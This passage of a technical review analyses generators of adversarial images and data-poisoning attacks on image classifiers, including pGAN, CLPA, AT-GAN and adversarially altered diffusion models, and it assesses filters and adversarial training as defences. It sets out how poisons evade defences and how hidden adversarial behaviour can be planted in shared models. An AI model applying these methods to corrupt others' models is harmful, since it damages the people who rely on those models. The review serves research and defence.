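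They give three reasons for the failure. Stable Diffusion's earlier training on a huge collection makes it resist new fine detail. It also compresses each image, which loses such detail, and its denoising tends to remove faint patterns as if they were noise. Lu and colleagues obtained much better results by changing the fine-tuning objective and designing a trigger that survives blurring, but their method requires control over the fine-tuning as well as the data.

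*Deceptive Diffusion* avoided all three obstacles because it trained its model from scratch on tiny, uncompressed images. Its proportional result may therefore not apply to fine-tuning a large image generator on a collection that contains some adversarial photographs.

Visible triggers are easier to pass on. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) includes an attack in which the diffusion model draws the correct class but always adds a magenta patch. The paper argues that inspecting the images may not raise suspicion because the labels are correct, but a bright patch in every image of one class seems likely to be noticed.

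### Generators that need the classifier

*Deceptive Diffusion* uses the classifier only to make its training images. Other generators of adversarial images use the classifier during training or each time they produce an image.

*Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (Jiang, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) introduces CycleAdvGAN, in which one generator turns clean images into adversarial ones and a second turns them back. Like CycleGAN, it uses two discriminators and a cycle loss. The adversarial training images come from the fast gradient sign method (the panda formula) or a version of it that takes several smaller steps.

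The method learns a corruption from two unpaired sets of images, but its training objective also includes a term based on the target classifier's predictions. This term rewards the first generator when the classifier mislabels the generated images, and the second when the classifier correctly labels the restored images. Training therefore requires labelled clean images, adversarial images and the classifier. After training, each generator needs only an image.

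The panda formula reduced one MNIST classifier's accuracy to 6.12%, and a generator trained on the resulting images reduced it to 2.54%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the corresponding figures were 10.27% and 5.2%. The second generator restored accuracy on the attacked images to 98.12% for MNIST but only 54.8% for CIFAR-10, where the classifier got 85% of clean images right.

Jiang and colleagues say the attack is stronger because the generator learned the distribution of adversarial examples. But the classifier's feedback alone could explain the improvement, because it rewards the generator for images the classifier gets wrong. Training without that feedback term would show how much a CycleGAN can learn about an attack from the two sets of images, but Jiang and colleagues do not report such a test.

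AT-GAN needs no adversarial images. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, first train an ordinary GAN to draw clean images of a requested class $c$ from random numbers $z$. They then copy this generator and adjust the copy to minimise

$$\alpha\,H\big(f(G_{\text{attack}}(z,c)),\,c'\big)+\beta\,\big\|G_{\text{original}}(z,c)+r-G_{\text{attack}}(z,c)\big\|_2.$$

The first term is small when the target classifier $f$ gives the wrong answer $c'$ that the attacker wants. The second term keeps the image close to what the original generator produces from the same numbers, apart from a little random noise $r$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two. Training requires labelled clean images and access to the classifier's gradients, but the finished generator works without the classifier. Unlike *Deceptive Diffusion*, the method also provides a clean counterpart for every adversarial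 image, since both generators can start from the same $z$.

On MNIST, AT-GAN succeeded on 90.0% to 99.7% of inputs to networks that had undergone repeated adversarial training, while a standard gradient attack succeeded on 5.9% to 81.1%. The comparison favours AT-GAN, because the standard attack had to keep the change to every pixel within a fixed limit, while AT-GAN is only penalised for larger changes. Some of its successes may be digits that no longer show the requested class. Wang and colleagues show examples and mark some as unrealistic, but don't report how often people agreed with the labels.

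*AdvDiffuser* (2023) uses an existing diffusion model unchanged. It adds an adversarial adjustment at every denoising step, so it has to query the classifier repeatedly while generating each image.

Beerens and Higham (2025) later showed in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* that someone with access to a classifier can slightly adjust a pre-trained diffusion model so that the classifier mislabels its images of a chosen class. Anyone who downloads the altered model can use it as usual, and images of other classes are largely unaffected. The effect varied widely between classes, from nearly complete for one kind of fish to almost absent for French horns.

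| Method | Starting material | Classifier needed in training | Classifier needed to make each image | Input for a new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceptive Diffusion* | Adversarial images with true labels | No | No | Noise and a label |
| CycleAdvGAN | Labelled clean images and adversarial images | Yes | No | A clean image |
| AT-GAN | Labelled clean images | Yes | No | Noise and a label |
| *AdvDiffuser* | A trained diffusion model | No | Yes | Noise |
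| Hidden behaviour | A trained diffusion model | Yes | No | Noise and a text prompt |

Only *Deceptive Diffusion* could work for someone who has adversarial images but no access to the classifier they were made against. It would still need the images' true labels.

### Whether other classifiers and people read the digits correctly

All the main results in *Deceptive Diffusion* use one classifier, the same one that PGDL2 attacked. Other classifiers might classify the generated digits correctly. If so, the images would be useful for testing or attacking that network, but a poisoned generator would do little harm to people who use a different classifier.

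AT-GAN and CycleAdvGAN suggest that the effect would partly carry over to other networks. AT-GAN's digits succeeded 98.7% of the time against the network used in its training, 65.3% against another normally trained network, and only 17% to 28% against adversarially trained versions of that second network. A second MNIST network classified 24% or 34% of CycleAdvGAN's digits correctly, depending on the attack used in training, while the original target classified less than 3% correctly.

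The classifier used for the original attack also matters. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa trained 36 models and found that perturbations made against adversarially trained models transfer better than those made against ordinary models. A diffusion model trained on these more transferable perturbations might therefore affect more classifiers, but this would need to be tested directly. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Katzir and Elovici found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial example will work on an unseen model.

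A transfer test would be hard to interpret unless people also checked the images. If several classifiers all label a generated "4" as a 9, they may share a weakness, or the image may simply look like a 9. The second is possible under PGDL2's limit, which allows a total change of 2, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. That is enough to turn 16 black pixels mid-grey, which could draw a faint line across the open top of a 4. The diffusion model has no such limit and may exaggerate these marks.

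Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) observed this kind of drift in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*. When they generated adversarial digits by balancing closeness to the original against how strongly the classifier assigned the image to another class, the results showed traces of both digits. They attribute the traces of the second digit to the classifier having partly learned what that digit looks like. The problem is likely to be worse with adversarially trained classifiers, because the images they assign most strongly to a class are clearly recognisable digits. These classifiers also produced the perturbations that transferred best in Awad and colleagues' experiments.

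Beerens and colleagues call their nines convincing and show 100 of them, but they did not ask independent people to identify the digits. The published version lists success across independent classifiers as future work. The follow-up on hidden behaviour also lacks both checks. It uses one classifier both to alter the diffusion model and to measure the result, and the researchers judged the pictures themselves.

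A basic human check would take little effort. In a pilot study for *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019), ten people judged adversarial versions of 50 MNIST digits, five from each class, along with clean reconstructions. The clean images are important because people found some of the originals blurry too. For *Deceptive Diffusion*, people could name digits generated by the clean and adversarial models, shown in random order without the requested labels. If they read both sets equally well, the 93.6% would be almost entirely the classifier's error.

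## Generators of poisoned training data

Beerens and colleagues proposed adding their generated adversarial digits to a classifier's training set to make the classifier more robust. Other researchers have built generators to lower the accuracy of any classifier that trains on the output. This is called an availability attack, and unlike a backdoor, it makes the classifier worse on ordinary inputs. The attacker may have a respectable motive. For example, a social media company could alter its users' photographs so that anyone who copies them from the site gets useless training data.

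A generator of poisoned data needs a training signal that indicates which images are harmful. If the attacker already has harmful examples, the generator can learn to imitate them, much as a CycleGAN learns to imitate snow. Otherwise, the attacker can train a classifier alongside the generator and reward the generator when the classifier's loss rises.

### Imitating a classifier's natural mistakes

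Every classifier gets some ordinary, correctly labelled images wrong, such as a ship photographed from an odd angle that it takes for an aeroplane. In *CLPA*, Zhao and Lao (2022) call these images "natural poisoned data" and train a GAN to make more like them. The generated images should still match their labels, which makes this a clean-label attack. Zhao and Lao point out that people or data-cleaning programs can screen out poisoned images that are visibly distorted or have wrong labels.

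Training has two phases. The first produces an ordinary GAN that draws a realistic picture of whatever class the user requests. For ImageNet, Zhao and Lao used BigGAN, a large published model that was already trained. The second phase fine-tunes this generator with a triplet loss, which moves its output towards the images that the classifier gets wrong. In its standard form, a triplet loss compares an anchor $a$ with a positive example $p$ and a negative example $n$:

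$$\max\big(0,\;d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance, usually between a network's internal features, and $m$ is a margin. The natural choice for this task is the generated image as the anchor, a misclassified image as the positive example and a correctly classified one as the negative. Suppose the margin is 1 and the generated image lies 3 units from the misclassified image and 2.5 from the correctly classified one, so the loss is 1.5. If training changes these distances to 2 and 3.5, the loss falls to 0.

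The attacker can tell that a classifier's prediction is wrong only by comparing it with the image's true class. The harmful samples in CLPA are therefore labelled, unlike the face company's 200 photographs. To sort the images, the attacker needs only predictions from the classifier, but a triplet loss on internal features also requires a network whose features the attacker can read. A stand-in classifier would probably work for both if different classifiers misclassify the same images.

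Zhao and Lao report that the attack works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against several kinds of model, that the images look plausible to people, and that they get past a defence based on singular value decomposition (SVD). This defence takes the internal features $h_i$ of all training images with the same label, finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most, and scores each image by

$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2,$$

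where $\bar h$ is the average. It then discards the images with the highest scores. Suppose 10% of the images are poisoned and lie 10 units from the rest along $v$. The average moves by 1 unit, so a poisoned image scores 81 and a clean one scores 1. The defence depends on the poisoned images forming a separate group. Natural mistakes are probably scattered among the other images of their class, so imitations of them would not stand out in this way.

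The design's weak point is its assumption that images a classifier gets wrong are harmful to train on. Difficult images with correct labels often help, because they show the classifier what it has yet to learn. They could still do harm if the generator makes so many that the classifier treats unusual features of a class as typical. Some of the natural images a classifier gets wrong also have wrong labels or don't clearly show any class, and a GAN that imitates those will produce mislabelled images. The most important comparison is with the same number of images from the first-phase generator, because replacing real photographs with generated ones can lower accuracy by itself.

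Zhao and Lao call CLPA the first clean-label availability attack, but several earlier methods slightly altered existing photographs and kept their labels. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) describe one of these as the first well-known attack of this type that works without access to the victim's model. Zhao and Lao's claim makes more sense if it is limited to attacks that generate whole new images.

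### pGAN: learning from the classifier's loss

The GAN with a third component that Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced, called pGAN, has no poisoned samples to copy. Its discriminator $D$ compares the generated images with genuine images of one class $t$, which is the label the attacker will put on the poisoned images. The classifier $C$ trains on a mixture of genuine and generated images. Each has its own objective:

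$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

$$W(C,G)=-\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[J(C,G(z),t)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P}\big[J(C,x,c)\big]\Big)$$

$P_t$ is the distribution of genuine images of class $t$, $J$ is the classifier's loss, and $\lambda$ is the share of generated images in the mixture. The whole game is

$$\min_G\max_{D,C}\;\alpha\,V(D,G)+(1-\alpha)\,W(C,G).$$

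The classifier raises $W$ by fitting its training data. The generator lowers the total by making images that pass for class $t$ but that the classifier still fits badly under that label. Each training round updates the discriminator and the classifier four times each and the generator once.

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between damage and the risk of detection. Suppose the attacker wants images labelled 5, and the generator could produce either an ordinary-looking 5 or an image halfway between a 5 and a 3. The generator's loss for an image is $\alpha\log(1-D)-(1-\alpha)J$, and lower is better.

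| Candidate image | Discriminator's score | Classifier's probability for "5" | Generator's loss, $\alpha=0.9$ | Generator's loss, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.47 | −0.36 |
| Halfway to a 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.62 | −1.50 |

Training favours the ordinary 5, which does no harm, when $\alpha=0.9$, and the ambiguous digit when $\alpha=0.1$. At $\alpha=1$ the classifier has no effect and pGAN becomes an ordinary GAN, while at $\alpha=0$ nothing keeps the output close to genuine data. Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated this with two overlapping clouds of points. At $\alpha=1$ the poisoned points matched the cloud whose label they carried, and at $\alpha=0.2$ they moved towards the overlap without becoming obvious outliers. At $\alpha=0$ they were far from the overlap.

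If $\lambda$, the share of generated images in the mixture, is low, these images barely affect the classifier, and the generator mostly learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore recommend a high $\lambda$ while pGAN trains, even if the attacker expects to poison only a small part of the victim's data.

#### How much damage pGAN did

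In the main test, a classifier had to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and the poisoned images carried the label 5. Before training, a filter removed images that lay too far from their nearest neighbours among trusted images of the same class, with the threshold set to let through 95% of genuine images. With $\alpha=0.1$, the classifier's error rose from 2.5% without poisoning to just over 12% when 40% of the training set was poisoned. Higher values of $\alpha$ raised the error less. On photographs of sneakers and ankle boots, the error started at 4.75% and rose less than for the digits.

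These percentages make the attack look more efficient than it is. The poisoned images replaced genuine 5s, which made up half the training set, so poisoning 40% of the set meant replacing 80% of the 5s.

The same caution applies to a test with all ten digits and 10,000 training images. Poisoning 4% of the data raised the share of 3s misclassified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while overall error rose only slightly. About a tenth of the digits are 5s, so if the poisoned images replaced genuine 5s as before, they would have made up roughly 40% of the images labelled 5. An attacker who supplies 4% of a large collection could reach that share only by concentrating on one class.

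The filter did little to stop the attack. For every $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, it rejected a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the genuine ones. The generator avoids rare kinds of image, so its output lies closer to the middle of the class than many real 5s do. The filter measures only distance, whereas a person checking labels might notice that some of the published examples look like a 3. The attacker in pGAN controls the labels, so an image need not show the digit on its label.

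Muñoz-González and colleagues also compared pGAN with a simpler attack that changes the labels of genuine digits close to the other class. In the filtered test, pGAN did more damage and produced only one type of error, while the label changes produced both. The researchers expect ordinary label flipping to do more harm than pGAN on unfiltered data. At 20% poisoning, the gap between the poisoned and clean classifiers shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

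In the strongest form of the attack, the attacker knows the victim's training data, classifier and loss function. An attacker who does not know the classifier can use a similar one, but the attack is then somewhat less effective.

pGAN rewards its generator when the classifier fits the generated images badly, whereas the attacker wants errors on clean test images. The two often go together, because a classifier that tries to learn that some 3-like shapes are 5s will misread real 3s. But poisoned images can also do great harm when the victim fits them perfectly.

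### Adversarial examples as training data

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, showed this without training a generator. Ideally, an attacker would choose the perturbations $\delta_i$ to maximise the loss on clean test data of a model trained on the perturbed images:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P}\big[J(\theta(\delta),x,c)\big],\qquad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i J(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,c_i).$$

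This is impractical, because each step would require working back through an entire training run. Fowl and colleagues instead train one network on clean data, fix its parameters $\theta^*$ and solve

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i J(\theta^*,x_i+\delta_i,c_i).$$

This method applies the idea behind the panda example over 250 small steps and changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Every altered image keeps its correct label. The table gives the test accuracy of a network trained from scratch on each version of CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 10%.

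| Training images | Accuracy on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56 |
| With random noise of the same maximum size | 90.52 |
| Altered by DeepConfuse, a learned generator | 31.10 |
| Unlearnable examples, altered to be too easy to fit | 19.85 |
| Adversarial, with original labels | 6.25 |
| Adversarial, with the fixed network's wrong answers as labels | 75.69 |

The calculated perturbations did far more harm than the learned generator, so a generator isn't needed to exploit the classifier's loss. Once trained, though, a generator may process new images faster. *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators* (2022) reports that DeepConfuse took 10 days to train on one graphics card, and introduces a generator that took 2.5 hours.

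#### Why correct labels can ruin a model

Suppose the attack alters a photograph of a dog until the fixed network classifies it as a cat. Fowl and colleagues argue that the perturbation contains real features of cats, too faint for a person to notice but useful to a network. A new network trained on this picture with the label "dog" learns to associate those cat features with dogs. When it is later given an ordinary photograph of a cat, it detects the same features and classifies the cat as a dog.

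Several experiments support this explanation. The victim network fitted 99.99% of the altered training images but recognised only 6.16% of the originals. Random noise did little harm, so unfamiliar pixels alone can't account for the result. When a variant of the attack moved each class towards a specific other class, the victim made the mistakes that this explanation predicts.

The last row of the table provides the strongest evidence. Changing the altered dog photograph's label from "dog" to "cat" looks wrong to a person, but making such changes throughout the training set raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. Fowl and colleagues also checked whether the fixed network's answers alone could have passed on this knowledge. They used that network to label house-number photographs and trained a new network on them, but the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower.

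On ImageNet, training on clean data gave 66.56% accuracy. The basic attack reduced this to 36.63%, and the version with chosen classes reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the basic attack pushes images into a fairly small number of classes, so the added features are poor predictors of an image's label and the victim model does not rely on them. With chosen classes, every dog image might carry the features of an ostrich, so those features predict the label "dog" very well.

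### When corrupted images repair a model

Adding clean images to the poisoned training set removes most of the damage. Fowl and colleagues varied the share of clean images in the set and compared the results with training on those clean images alone. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Clean share | CIFAR-10: clean images only | CIFAR-10: with poisoned images added | ImageNet: clean images only | ImageNet: with poisoned images added |
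|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

When at least half of the data was clean, adding the poisoned images lowered accuracy by up to 1.6 points, which supports Fowl and colleagues' conclusion that the victim might as well discard them. When only a tenth was clean, adding them raised accuracy by about 3 points on both datasets, and the gain on CIFAR-10 is too large to be due to variation between runs. The likely reason is that the faint cat features now go with the label "dog" in some images and "cat" in others, so the network has to rely more on features that predict the label in both.

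Correct labels have opposite effects for triggers and adversarial perturbations. When the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, correctly labelled examples repair a backdoored network. When the training set consists entirely of fixed adversarial images, correct labels ruin the network's accuracy and wrong labels restore most of it. The difference probably comes from the information in the corruption. Sunglasses don't show who is wearing them, so a network can learn from correctly labelled examples to ignore them, whereas an adversarial perturbation contains features of a class.

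Adversarial training also uses adversarial images with correct labels, but it makes networks more robust because it computes new perturbations against the current network at every step. If the network starts to treat faint cat features as a sign of a dog, the next perturbations will exploit that mistake and training will correct it. When Fowl and colleagues used adversarial training on their own poisoned CIFAR-10 images, in the version with chosen classes, accuracy reached 83.01% without any clean training images.

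The following points about training on synthetic adversarial images are inferences that the experiments above did not test. A classifier trained only on digits from Beerens and colleagues' diffusion model, with the requested digits as labels, might fail on ordinary handwriting. Adding the same images to a large set of clean digits would probably do little harm. It might not make the classifier much more robust either, because the images reflect the weaknesses of the network that was originally attacked and don't change as the new classifier learns.

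Another mistake would be to label the adversarial images with the attacked classifier. The relabelling result suggests that a network trained on those labels could do fairly well on clean images, which would make the labels look acceptable. But the network would also learn to rely on the features that the attack manipulates, so it would probably repeat the attacked classifier's errors.

Generated snow and sunglasses should be safer if the transferred labels are right and the training set includes clean photographs, as it did in the studies by Robey, Veldanda and their colleagues. The hidden signals that a CycleGAN can leave in its output may be an exception, especially if a classifier trains on generated images alone. Training classifiers on the same generated images with and without the clean originals would test this directly.

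### How the poisons fare against training methods and filters

Most ordinary defences did little in Fowl and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 11.94% with blurred images, 6.55% with random noise added to the images, 24.61% with noise added to the training updates, and 15.86% with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Only adversarial training worked well, but on clean ImageNet data it lowers one standard network's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%.

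Some later poisons were designed specifically to withstand adversarial training. *ECLIPSE* (2024) mentions two. Fang, in *Re-Thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, reports another, which lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained models by up to about 30% compared with the best earlier methods.

A victim can also change the learning method. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, found that earlier poisons lose much of their effect when the victim's method differs from the one the attacker planned for. This is consistent with Fowl and colleagues' result that one set of poisoned images worked on five different networks, because all five learned from labels in the same ordinary way. However, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues found that self-supervised learning, which first learns from images without their labels, often did much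 worse on poisoned data than on clean data.

A more serious limit is that the attacker must alter almost the whole training set. Yu and Sakuma (2024) report in *Beyond Full Poisoning* that existing availability attacks fail when the attacker can alter only part of the data, which agrees with Fowl and colleagues' results for mixed sets. Yu and Sakuma's own attack lowers performance by more than 30% in this setting, so including clean images in the training set may not protect against newer attacks.

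*BridgePure* provides the most direct recent evidence on Fowl and colleagues' poison, called TAP in that paper. Cleaning the images restored almost all of the lost accuracy using 4,000 pairs of original and altered images, but less using 500. The poison therefore does not reliably stop someone who can create such pairs by submitting their own images to the protection tool. It is a greater obstacle to someone who has only the altered images.

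Smutny (2025), in *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators*, trained a GAN on a single class and used its discriminator to filter out images that didn't belong to that class. After calibration on genuine images of the class, the discriminator caught all the tested poison once the perturbation size reached 0.20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is more than six times the limit of 8/255 that Fowl and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show that the filter would catch their images.

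*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes generated poison as significantly harder to detect than perturbed training images. pGAN evaded the distance filter, which supports this claim for one simple defence. A discriminator filter might do no better, since pGAN's generator already trains against a discriminator. But a filter that compares each image with its label could work where the distance filter fails, because many of pGAN's most damaging 5s look partly like 3s. CLPA's images would be harder for such a filter to catch if people find them plausible, as Zhao and Lao report.
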